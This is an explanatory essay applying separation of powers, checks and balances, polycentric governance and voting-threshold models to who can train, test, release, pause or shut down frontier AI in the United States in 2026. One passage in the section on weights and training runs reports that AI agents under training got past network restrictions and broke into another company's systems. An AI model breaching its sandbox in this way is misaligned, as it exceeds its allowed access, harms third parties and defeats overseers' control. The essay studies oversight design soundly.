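# Separation of powers and polycentric governance applied to frontier AI development

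## What is divided when authority over AI is divided

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and its developers are the companies or government projects that train them. AI policy researchers disagree about how widely control of the technology should be shared. Some favor a central project, a single government-led effort that would do all of a country's or an alliance's frontier training. Others would keep several centers of authority, each able to make binding decisions on some matter without another's permission.

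People fear both a single central project and several competing ones. With a central project, everyone outside it would depend on the restraint of whoever ran it. Powerful people ordinarily need colleagues, suppliers, voters and even rivals, which restrains their conduct. The leaders of a project far ahead of all competitors would need other people less, and anyone who wanted their power would have only one organization to take over. With several centers, safety depends on the least careful of them. A developer that stops to test its system may fall behind one that doesn't, and nobody has the authority to slow them all down.

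### Tyranny and faction

Much of the vocabulary for these fears comes from the Federalist Papers, the essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote in 1787 and 1788 to defend the proposed United States Constitution. In Federalist 47, Madison called the gathering of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", whether the rulers were one, few or many, hereditary or elected. By this definition, even a mild and popular government would be a tyranny if the same people held all three powers. Madison took his reasoning from the French jurist Montesquieu. People who both write and enforce the laws can write oppressive ones, knowing they will control enforcement. If they also judge disputes, the victim of a bad law has nobody else to turn to.

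Federalist 10 defines a faction as a group, in the minority or the majority, whose members act together from a shared passion or interest against the rights of others or the common good. Madison thought nobody could remove the causes of faction without abolishing liberty or giving every citizen the same opinions, so he looked for ways to limit the effects. Voting prevents a minority faction from passing its program into law, though it can still obstruct the government. A majority faction is harder to control, and Madison proposed a large republic as the remedy. A large republic contains so many interests that an oppressive majority is unlikely to form, and people who might join one have trouble finding each other and acting together.

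Madison's argument depends on there being many scattered interests, but frontier AI has few developers. Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have a clear lead, and a few others follow. Three firms can coordinate far more easily than thousands of scattered interests can, so having several developers gives much weaker protection than Madison's argument might suggest.

### Four ideas about dividing authority

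Separation of powers divides the functions of government among different bodies: a legislature makes law, an executive carries it out, and courts settle disputes about it.

Checks and balances give each of those bodies some power to block or correct the others, as when a president vetoes a bill or a senate rejects a nominee. They divide the final say over a particular decision. A constitution could separate functions without giving any body power over the others, but Madison doubted that written boundaries would last without such checks.

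Federalism divides authority between a national government and regional governments, each with its own powers over the same people. California used its powers to pass the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the state's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond California. Congress can limit the states' powers through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

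Polycentric governance is a looser idea, in which many formally independent centers of authority take account of one another under shared rules. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren introduced it to the study of American metropolitan areas in 1961, and Elinor Ostrom later developed it in work on shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. A polycentric system divides problems among centers of different sizes, some of which may be private associations or companies. When the centers fail to coordinate on what affects them all, the result is fragmentation, so a country with many centers may be either polycentric or fragmented.

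### Six powers over frontier AI

None of these ideas was developed for AI, and "legislative, executive and judicial" is an awkward fit for a company that trains a model. Six specific powers are more useful categories: control of computing power, control of model weights, the decision to train, safety evaluation, the decision to release, and government use. In the United States in late 2026, different people hold these powers, and some are far more divided than others.

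Computing power comes from very large data centers full of specialized chips. The political scientist Allison Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, argues that the same firm trains the model, owns the infrastructure and sets the terms of access. This fits Google well but other developers less well. Stanger reports that a single frontier laboratory has committed to $250 billion in future purchases from one cloud provider, which it would not need to do if it owned all its machines. The cloud companies, which Stanger expects to spend about $700 billion on new infrastructure this year, therefore have power over some developers. The federal government also has some control over computing power because the Commerce Department licenses the export of advanced chips, though this mainly affects foreign buyers.

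Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Control over weights is tight for the most capable models but loosens quickly below them. The leading American developers keep their best models' weights private, while some other developers, many of them Chinese, publish theirs. Nobody can recall a published copy. The hardware needed to run one is also becoming more common. Stanger describes a laptop chip that Nvidia and Microsoft announced in May, which can run a model with 120 billion weights.

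Several companies can decide to train a model, and no outside body shares in any one company's decision. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, expressly gives officials no authority to create a mandatory license for developing or releasing a model. A company with the money and the chips can begin a training run without federal approval.

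Safety evaluation has more participants, though few are independent. The government tests some models, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes too far in saying that claims about safety still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from evaluators they choose. In May, the Commerce Department signed new agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Under the June order, the National Security Agency (NSA) also helps run a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

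The civilian testing body began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. It has been renamed twice and is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its independence is in doubt. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported in November that the center's staff were reporting to the White House, that it had no permanent leader and that it had stopped publishing its research. The center has since released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" is the administration's term for AI and "uplift" means the extra ability a system gives its users. The draft offers advice on how to test, but outsiders need published results on particular models to check a company's claims.

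Developers have also promised to let others check their work. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which implies that no court will enforce it.

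During 2026, the decision to release a model passed, at least in part, from developers to the government. In April, Anthropic chose on its own to withhold its most capable model from the public and offered it to about 50 vetted partners, as Stanger recounts. Trump's June order set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the action as a ban on foreigners' use of Fable. In practice, it also cut off the American public's access to both models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.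 Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal advocacy group, concludes that release now requires a license in all but name. Two cases are a thin basis for that, and nobody knows what would have happened to OpenAI had it refused. Still, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the company had planned an open launch and changed course because the government asked. The power to delay a release is real even if its limits are unclear. They are hard to find out, too: as of mid-October the administration had not published the framework that governs the arrangement, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists which models it covers among the things outsiders do not know. (Adam Conner also wrote the Center's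 article, so the two are one voice.)

Government use is the power to decide which officials may put frontier AI to work, and for what. The executive branch holds most of it. The Department of War uses AI in military planning, and developers influence the terms through their contracts. The other branches have no settled claim to equal access. Marginal Revolution's *AGI and the division of powers within government*, a blog post written when GPT-4 was current, imagined a system that could outdo human analysts at policy, campaign strategy and geopolitics while access to it stayed scarce. It asked whether any member of the House could consult the system, whether the president could veto other people's access, and whether the opposition's candidate would have any. The Center for American Progress raises a similar worry about the June order, under which the government helps choose the partners who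 see a model early. In its hypothetical case, which no public rule excludes, an administration secretly includes one party's national committee and leaves out the other's.

### The narrow corridor

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) treats fear of a central project and fear of a free-for-all as two sides of one problem. It starts from the "narrow corridor" of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who compare the capacity of the state with the power of society to resist it and make demands on it. They call a state too weak to keep order or protect rights an "absent Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, and one strong enough to suppress society a "despotic Leviathan". Liberty survives in the corridor between the two. Staying there takes constant effort, because state and society both keep trying to expand their power and new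 technology can shift the balance between them.

Factory work, for example, strengthened ordinary people against autocratic elites because large industrial workforces made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Bullock and colleagues expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to shift the balance again, in either direction. They define AGI as systems at the level of the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks. A government can regulate only what it can measure, and AI that analyzes vast amounts of data as they arrive would let officials monitor individuals far more closely than any human bureaucracy could. That would push the state toward despotism. If companies and private groups gained the same abilities, they might outperform public institutions or escape their control, and the state would lose its authority.

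On this account, putting all frontier AI in a government project risks the first outcome, and spreading it without limit risks the second. The argument is a useful warning against overcorrecting for either danger, but a weaker guide to particular decisions. It rests on historical analogy, and nobody has a measure of the corridor's width or of where the United States now stands in it. Developers are also hard to place in this framework. A company whose models outclass the government's may weaken the state, while the same company working under official pressure may strengthen it, and citizens do not necessarily gain power in either case. A state's strength is also separate from how widely its authority is shared, since Madison wanted a national government that was both stronger than its predecessor and internally divided.

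### Ownership, functions and oversight

"Dividing power over AI" can mean three things. Dividing ownership spreads frontier systems among several developers. Dividing functions assigns training, testing and release to different bodies, which a government could do even within a single central project. Dividing oversight lets several bodies inspect or correct the same decision, and can leave ownership and functions unchanged.

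Ownership of frontier AI in the United States is divided among a handful of companies, but each company keeps most functions together. The company that trains a model also runs most of its tests and usually proposes its release. Oversight is also less divided than it looks, because the NSA, the Commerce Department, CAISSI and the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, all answer to the president. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the task force has no statutory authority. The bodies independent of the president are Congress, the courts and the states. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will use hearings and subpoenas to examine military uses of AI and CAISSI's independence.

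A remedy for one kind of concentration may do nothing about another. Splitting a developer into three companies would create rivals, but it would not give outsiders the power to stop a dangerous release, and three companies could then make such a release instead of one. Placing a central project under independent inspectors would give outsiders that power, but if a faction captured both the project and its inspectors, there would be no rival developer to oppose it.

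## The decision rule: who can act alone and who can block

The effect of dividing authority depends on how many centers of authority must agree before something happens. If any one of five companies can publish a dangerous model, one careless company is enough to release it. If publication instead requires approval from all of five agencies, there are still five centers of authority, but a single cautious agency can block it.

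### Five centers and one decision

Call the number of centers n and the number that must agree k. Suppose each center backs a proposal with probability p and decides independently of the others. The chance that at least k of them back it is

P = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j centers out of n. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, used this formula to study how organizations approve projects.

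Suppose five centers decide independently, and each has a 5% chance of backing a harmful act. These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for real institutions. If any center can act alone, the act is avoided only when all five decline, which has probability 0.95^5, or 77.4%, so the act happens 22.6% of the time. If three must agree, there are ten possible trios, and the chance that a given trio agrees while the other two centers decline is 0.05^3 × 0.95^2, about one in 8,900. Multiplying by ten and adding the small chances that four or five agree gives 0.12%. If all five must agree, the chance is about one in 3.2 million.

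A useful act that each center would back with probability 90% is almost certain to happen if any one center can act alone. It happens 99.1% of the time if three must agree, but only 59.0% if all five must. Requiring three centers instead of one therefore removes nearly all of the harm and loses less than 1% of the benefit, while going from three to five removes very little more harm and loses about 40% of the benefit.

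Requiring approval from three of the five centers looks good here because the centers are good at telling harmful acts from useful ones. If they approved both kinds equally often, changing k, the number of approvals required, would change how many acts went ahead but not the share that were useful.

### Centers under common control

In practice, centers often don't decide independently. Most of the federal agencies that oversee AI answer to the president, so one set of orders could determine how they all vote. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a system in which states vote on rules built into AI chips. According to the paper, a state could split its votes among several independent representatives, but it would have an incentive to make them vote as a bloc.

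Suppose there is a 20% chance that one faction controls all five centers and votes as one, and that this faction has the same 5% chance of supporting the harmful act as a single center. The risk is then 0.2 × 5%, plus 0.8 times the risk with independent centers. If three of the five centers must agree, the total is 1.1%, about nine times the earlier figure.

| Centers that must agree | Harmful act, independent centers | Harmful act, 20% chance of common control | Useful act, independent centers |
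|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 19.1% | 99.999% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 99.95% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 91.9% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 59.0% |

Above three, a higher threshold barely reduces the risk, because a faction that holds every vote can meet any threshold. (Common control slightly lowers the risk when one center can act alone, since the harmful act then gets one chance instead of five.)

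The 5% figure is probably too low for the faction, because people who work to capture five institutions usually want something the institutions would have refused. If the faction wants the harmful act with probability 50%, the three-of-five risk rises to 10.1%. If it is certain to want the act, the risk is 20.1%.

High thresholds help against partial capture. A faction that controls three of five centers can act under a three-of-five rule, but under unanimity it also needs the other two, and the chance of getting both is 0.25%. Shared mistakes can do as much damage as shared control. If five agencies all rely on one developer's test results, a flawed test can mislead all of them.

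### The costs of losing a vote and of reaching agreement

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, explained the choice of a decision rule with two curves. Each curve plots a cost to one member of a group against the number of members who must agree.

The first is the harm a member suffers from decisions that go against them. It is highest when any one person can act for the whole group, and it falls as more people must agree. It reaches zero when everyone must agree, because members will veto any decision that would harm them.

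The second is the cost of reaching agreement. It rises slowly at first, since a proposer who meets one stubborn member can turn to another. It rises steeply near unanimity, because every member's consent becomes necessary and each can hold out for most of the gain. The group may then never make some good bargains. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the same book, Buchanan and Tullock treat this cost as the only economic reason to accept less than unanimity.

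The best rule for the member is the one where the sum of the two curves is lowest. Nothing in the argument makes a simple majority special. If a decision could severely harm a member, the first curve stays high until nearly everyone must agree, so the best threshold is higher.

Letting anyone act is also different from naming one person to decide. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where any resident can order road repairs at the taxpayers' expense, and argue that a single roads commissioner would cost the average taxpayer less. One decision-maker also does better in the worked example, where one named center commits the harmful act 5% of the time, while five centers that can each act alone produce it 22.6% of the time. This is a serious argument for a central project, but it fails if the project's leaders are more than 22.6% likely to want the act.

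The theory fits frontier AI imperfectly. It assumes that the people choosing a rule don't know whether they will later be on the winning or losing side, and Buchanan and Tullock accept that it fails when one coalition has a clear and lasting advantage. Leading developers know they are ahead. Unanimity also protects only those who have a vote, so five developers could all agree to a release that endangers everyone else.

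Sah and Stiglitz assume instead that members want the same thing but make mistakes. Their best threshold depends on how often members err and on the ratio of expected harm from all the bad proposals to expected benefit from all the good ones. With the 5% and 90% figures, requiring three of five approvals is best while that ratio is between about 0.4 and 65, four is best up to about 11,000, and five is best beyond that. If one proposal in ten is harmful, four approvals become best once a harmful act does about 580 times as much harm as a useful one does good, and five at about 100,000 times. Few ordinary decisions have stakes like that, but publishing a model that could help people build weapons might.

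These thresholds again assume independence. With a 20% chance of common control, a harmful act gets unanimous approval 1.0% of the time and a useful one 65% of the time. Even unanimous approval then justifies the act only if the ratio is below about 65. Above that, the group needs more independent reviewers or should not go ahead.

### Many to approve, few to stop

A mistaken refusal usually causes a delay, and the group can vote again, but nobody can correct a mistaken approval of an irreversible act. So it makes sense to require many centers to approve such an act and to let a few of them stop it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that people control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent it beforehand. Its illustrations are the two officers who must turn separate keys in nuclear procedures, the rocket launch that any one station can hold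 with a "no-go", and the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota line stop the factory. The paper doesn't claim that these arrangements would transfer directly to AI.

If k of n centers must approve an act before it begins, any n − k + 1 of them can block it, so under unanimity a single center can block it. Stopping an activity already under way, such as a training run, is a separate decision and can have its own threshold.

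When stopping a project is easy, some stops will be needless. Suppose each of five centers independently objects to a useful project 10% of the time. If one objection is enough to stop the project, it will be stopped 41% of the time. Requiring two objections cuts that to 8.1%. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) describes software tests, far simpler than any real institution, in which several parties voted on changes to a shared model. A two-of-three majority passed a change that harmed the third party. Under a veto, a mistaken party blocked the correct fix in 32 of 200 randomly generated cases.

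A rule that needs two objections to block does much worse when a danger is hard to see. If each center has only a 30% chance of noticing a problem, this rule catches it 47% of the time, compared with 83% for a rule that needs one objection. The two-objection rule may look better when each center spots a danger 95% of the time, because it then rarely misses one.

Keeping stops short and checking the reasons for them also limits the harm they can do. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a brief emergency stop that only an independent body could extend. In *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, the conflicts were resolved by a rule that let a veto stand only if an outside tester re-measured the disputed cases.

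The decision rule determines what happens when the centers fail to agree. In the chip system that Aarne and Petrie consider simplest, every approver, most likely a major state or bloc, must sign a change to the rules. If new evidence called for a tighter limit, any one of them could refuse, so the most risk-tolerant approver would set the level of caution for everybody. The rules also expire, perhaps after three months, and the chips then lock unless the rules are renewed. If renewal also required every signature, any approver could threaten to shut down everyone's chips unless the others made concessions. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. But if that number were too small, a few states could publicly agree to a stricter rule and secretly keep the old one running on their own chips.

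### Weights, training runs and shutdowns

Publishing a model's weights should require the highest threshold for approval, since nobody can take back the copies. In the United States the threshold is low. A developer can generally publish its own weights without another developer's consent, although the government has some informal power to delay a release. The chance that at least one developer misjudges and publishes also rises with the number of developers, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If each developer independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one publishes is 22.6% with five developers and 40.1% with ten.

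Hardware could raise the number of bodies that must agree before a model is released. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training and an outside body must supply a key before anyone can deploy or transfer the model. The key could be split among five bodies so that four would have to agree. The lock would not stop a developer from misusing the model internally, or affect developers whose chips lack it. Fewer approvals would be enough for offering a model through a company's own servers, which is easier to reverse because the company can withdraw access.

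A developer can halt a training run and save its work, so starting one is less final than publishing weights. But serious harm can happen before release. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing got past network restrictions and broke into parts of another company's systems. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The risk of harm before release is a reason to require more than one approval before the largest runs and to let any one overseer interrupt them.

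One company can stop its own training run, but stopping everyone's is much harder. Anthropic believes a credible slowdown needs several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others have stopped too (Quartz, 2026). At present, any developer can start alone, but a general halt requires all of them to agree, which is the reverse of the sensible rule. If each of five developers independently had a 90% chance of joining a justified pause, all five would join only 59% of the time. In one version of an earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, a single auditor would test several developers' models, and all the developers would pause if any model failed. That makes stopping easy among the developers who sign up, though one faulty audit could stop them all.

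Shutting down a running system should take the fewest people, if its operators can safely restart it. But if hospitals depend on the system, a shutdown could do lasting harm, so more than one center should have to approve it. A bill introduced in the House in July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for companies that failed to comply (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A Senate draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

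A dangerous model is more likely to be stopped if any one of several bodies can stop it than if only one department can. If each body misses 5% of dangers, independently of the others, five bodies will all miss the same danger about once in 3.2 million times. A department that alone decides when a stop ends can also use it as leverage to demand changes. The Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Whatever that work involved, letting one body begin a stop but requiring several to prolong it would reduce a single department's leverage.

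## Separation of powers: how branches restrain each other

Requiring several approvals protects people only if the approvers are able and willing to refuse. Eighteenth-century constitutional writers worked out how to give officials both the ability and the will to refuse, and most later designs borrow from them.

### Montesquieu and Madison

An older tradition of mixed government, which *The 31st Annual McDonald Lecture in Constitutional Studies* (2022) traces to Aristotle, combined rule by one person, the few and the many, each with their own reasons to resist the others. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu divided government by function instead, but let the functions overlap. In the England he described, the king could veto laws, and parliament could examine how ministers had carried them out. He wanted parliament to approve taxes every year, because an executive with a permanent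 income would no longer need its cooperation.

Critics of the American Constitution complained that it mixed the branches' powers. The president's veto, for instance, gives the executive a share in lawmaking. Madison replied in Federalist 47 and 48 that some mixing was needed to keep the branches separate, since a branch with no part in another's work cannot restrain the other.

Federalist 48 explains why Madison distrusted "parchment barriers", boundaries that exist only in a written constitution. Virginia's constitution forbade any branch to exercise another's powers, yet its legislature often decided disputes that belonged in court. In Pennsylvania, a council reviewing the government's conduct found that the legislature had changed judges' salaries, which the constitution required it to keep fixed. The texts were clear, but nobody had both the power to stop the legislature and a reason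 to try. The White House accord that AI developers signed in September has the same weakness.

Madison's *The Federalist 51* (1788) proposes giving officials in each branch "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the other branches. The means are powers such as the veto, and the motive is ambition. A senator whose importance depends on the Senate's powers will defend them out of self-interest, which benefits the public. The method doesn't require officials to be virtuous, but they must lose something when their office loses power.

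Officials also need protection from the people they are supposed to resist. Madison wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others or setting their pay. If Congress controlled judges' pay, he wrote, their independence in everything else "would be merely nominal". He accepted a looser rule for choosing judges because the job requires unusual qualifications. He relied on permanent tenure to end their dependence on whoever appointed them. A safety team inside an AI developer would not be independent by Madison's standard if the chief executive it had to resist set its budget and could dismiss its head, even if it had formal power to delay a release.

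Madison expected the legislature to dominate a republic, so he wanted to split it into two houses and strengthen the president. With frontier AI, the executive is the strongest branch, so the same reasoning would now favor dividing its powers over AI and strengthening Congress and the courts.

### A model of two branches

*Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) uses a formal model to examine when dividing power protects citizens and when it only adds officials who can exploit them. In the model, an executive and a legislature want to take public money for their own purposes, but also to stay in office. Voters first set a standard of performance. Officials then make policy and may take some of the money. Finally, voters see how they have fared and either re-elect the officials or replace them. Voters cannot recover the money or enforce a campaign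 promise, so dismissal is their only punishment.

How much voters can demand depends on how much dismissal hurts. Persson (2020), in *Partisan Politics and Political Agency*, a set of lecture notes, works through the case of a single politician. Let T be the most the politician could take in one term, R the value of staying in office, and r the amount that voters tolerate. The politician respects the limit only if

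r + R ≥ T

Suppose, for illustration, that T is 120 and R is 60. Voters must then tolerate the politician taking 60, because under any stricter limit the politician would do better to take everything and leave.

Now split the job between two branches, each able to take money without the other's consent. Split the value of office too, so that each post is worth 30. A branch that respects its limit gets r + 30, and a branch that ignores it gets whatever the other has left, 120 − r. These are equal when r is 45, so the two branches together take 90, and citizens are worse off than under one ruler. An earlier version of the article, *Separation of powers and accountability* (1997), calls this a "common pool" problem: when one branch holds back, it leaves more for the other to take. (If each post were still worth 60, the total would be 60 again. The extra loss comes from each branch having less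 to lose.)

Persson and colleagues found that citizens do better when the branches must agree on policy and have conflicting interests. Suppose the legislature sets taxes, the executive spends the money, and useful public services cost 25. The legislature has no reason to raise more than 25, because the executive would keep any surplus and voters would punish the legislators for the tax. The executive could steal the 25 but would then lose an office worth 30, so neither branch takes any money for itself.

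This arrangement fails if the branches can make a secret deal and trust each other to share. Together they can then raise 120 and take 60 each, which is twice what each office is worth. To prevent that, voters must tolerate total takings of 60, as they would with a single ruler.

| Arrangement | Officials take | Citizens keep, including services |
|---|---|---|
| One politician | 60 | 60 |
| Two branches, each able to take alone | 90 | 30 |
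| One branch taxes, the other spends, no deal between them | 0 | 120 |
| One branch taxes, the other spends, with a secret deal | 60 | 60 |

The model assumes that voters all coordinate on one standard, which Persson calls unrealistic but useful for finding the best they could hope for. It still gives a good test for proposals to divide power over AI. If the NSA and the Commerce Department could each commandeer a developer's model for their own purposes, the second agency would add a danger without restraining the first. If one agency had to authorize the use and the other had to supply the computing power, each could stop the other. But both answer to the president, which makes a secret deal between them easy.

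The inequality also shows why frontier AI could weaken elections as a deterrent. When T rises and R stays the same, voters have to tolerate more. The threat of dismissal would not deter an official who could use AI to hold power permanently. This is a reason to limit how much any one office can seize, as well as to punish officials afterwards.

### Parties, voters and the limits of law

In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that officials follow their party, rather than identifying with their branch as Madison assumed. NYU Law's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned* summarizes their thesis as the claim that competition between parties, rather than between branches, is the central dynamic of American government. When one party holds the presidency and both houses, its members in Congress often gain more from the president's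 success than from defending Congress. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) calls members "situational constitutionalists" if their defense of Congress depends on the circumstances. A shared party makes the secret deal in the model much easier to keep.

Levinson and Pildes are largely right that whether Congress checks a president depends on which party controls it. But a party can use Congress against a president only because the two are elected separately. From January, for example, the new Democratic majorities in Congress can use its committees against a Republican president.

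Polarization may even make separate branches more valuable. Voters who dislike the other party's policies will often keep a dishonest leader of their own party, so elections do little to discipline that leader. In *Separation of powers with ideological parties*, Forteza and Pereyra (2021) modeled politicians who care about both policy and money. In the working-paper version, they found that separation of powers clearly helps voters where politics is highly polarized and elections are uncompetitive.

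A legislature can also give powers to the opposition. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag can force an inquiry. A similar rule in Congress could let the minority on an oversight committee demand an AI model's test results without first having to win a majority.

Voters sometimes remove checks themselves. Forteza and Pereyra (2017) describe constitutional changes that moved power to the president with the support of 72% of voters in Venezuela in 1999, 64% in Ecuador in 2008 and 61% in Bolivia in 2009. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) suggests that these voters may have been acting sensibly. Checks limit how much politicians can enrich themselves in office, which makes them cheaper to bribe. A wealthy elite can then buy the policies it failed to win at the polls. An unchecked president steals more but also costs more to bribe,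 so poorer voters may accept the theft in return for redistribution.

To see why the price rises, suppose a politician's satisfaction equals the square root of the money they have. A bribe of 100 gives 10 units of satisfaction to someone with nothing, but only about 2.4 to someone who already has 400. To give the second politician 10 units, the elite would have to pay 500. Acemoglu and colleagues find that checks are less likely to emerge when the elite is well organized and inequality is high. Their case studies of the same three countries, and a Latin American survey, are consistent with the model.

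The argument is about countries where institutions are weak and bribery is a major concern, so it doesn't show that removing checks is wise in general. Voters can also misjudge whether weakening checks will benefit them. In a laboratory experiment by Forteza, Mussio and Pereyra (2020), participants acting as voters could weaken the controls on an executive when those controls blocked a reform. They did so when the reform would help them, as the theory predicted, but also when it would hurt them, and they earned less as a result. A public frustrated by deadlock over AI might make the same mistake, which is a reason to make checks hard to repeal quickly. The point about bribery applies more directly to AI. A developer that could hire a government inspector at several times their salary can influence that inspector cheaply, so inspectors' pay and limits on their later employment matter alongside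 their formal powers.

In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that law does much to restrain presidents. In a crisis, Congress and the courts find out what is happening after the president does, and they know less about it. Congress responds by granting the president broad powers, and judges hesitate to overrule officials on facts that courts cannot check. Posner and Vermeule argue that politics restrains presidents more than law does. Presidents need to win elections and need people to believe them, so they have reasons to publish information or appoint members of the other party.

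Posner and Vermeule's point about information fits frontier AI well, because the executive runs the classified tests and a judge would find it hard to dispute its account of what a model can do. But political restraint also depends on law, which sets election dates, protects the witnesses and reporters who inform voters, and gives a president's opponents a clear violation to point to. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and he gave them back. Presidents have also been restrained by needing officials to carry out their orders, though AI could weaken that restraint by doing the officials' work.

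### An AI regulator after Trump v. Slaughter

For most of the past century, when Congress wanted a regulator to have some independence from the president, it usually created a commission of several members who served fixed terms. The president could dismiss them only for a cause such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

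On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without alleging misconduct, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so the president must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises part of it. The FTC writes binding rules, enforces them in its own hearings and sues companies in federal court, and the Court counted all of this as executive power.

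Roberts argued that this arrangement protects the public because voters know whom to blame when one person is in charge. He relied on Hamilton's view that a divided executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", and on a 1789 speech in which Madison described a "chain of dependence" from the lowest officer to the president and from the president to the community. Federalist 51 partly supports each side. Madison's rules on appointment and pay concern independence between branches, but he also praised the practice of arranging lesser offices so that each could check the others.

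The Federal Reserve kept its protection in *Trump v. Cook*, decided five to four the same day. Roberts cited the founders' belief that "monetary policy should not be subject to political interference", according to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026). The law firm FBT Gibbons, in *In Trump v. Slaughter, Supreme Court Issues Landmark Opinion Regarding Federal Agencies*, cautions that the Court left open whether a president may ultimately remove a governor for cause. An AI regulator could hardly use the same exception, because it rests on a tradition dating to the country's first national banks.

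Dozens of other commissions have similar rules, but the president can now probably remove their members at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026), in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies that oversee energy development*, report critics' fears for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an obvious precedent for an agency that would license a dangerous technology. Members of a federal AI commission that licensed models, wrote binding rules or fined developers would very likely be removable at will too.

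The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a commission to have a minimum number of members present, or to act only by a supermajority that needs support from the minority party. But a president who can fire the minority members can leave their seats empty, and a strict rule would then stop the commission from acting. That would block every model release if developers needed a license, and leave developers unsupervised if they didn't.

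Testers may be easier to make independent than the officials who act on the tests. The Court suggested that a body with no executive power might still be exempt from the president's removal power. An institute that tested models and published the results, without giving orders, might qualify. Congress could also put the testers in its own branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court barred Congress from giving executive duties to the head of that office, so testers in the legislative branch could warn the public but not block a release.

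Moving CAISSI's tests to such an institute would therefore protect the test findings better than turning CAISSI into a licensing commission. CAISSI's current staff may be less protected than they appear, because *Slaughter* also raised doubts about some civil servants' job security. Federal judges keep their tenure, so a statute could require a judge's approval before the government extended a block on a model. The president also cannot dismiss state regulators, which is part of what Madison meant by the "double security" of a federal system.

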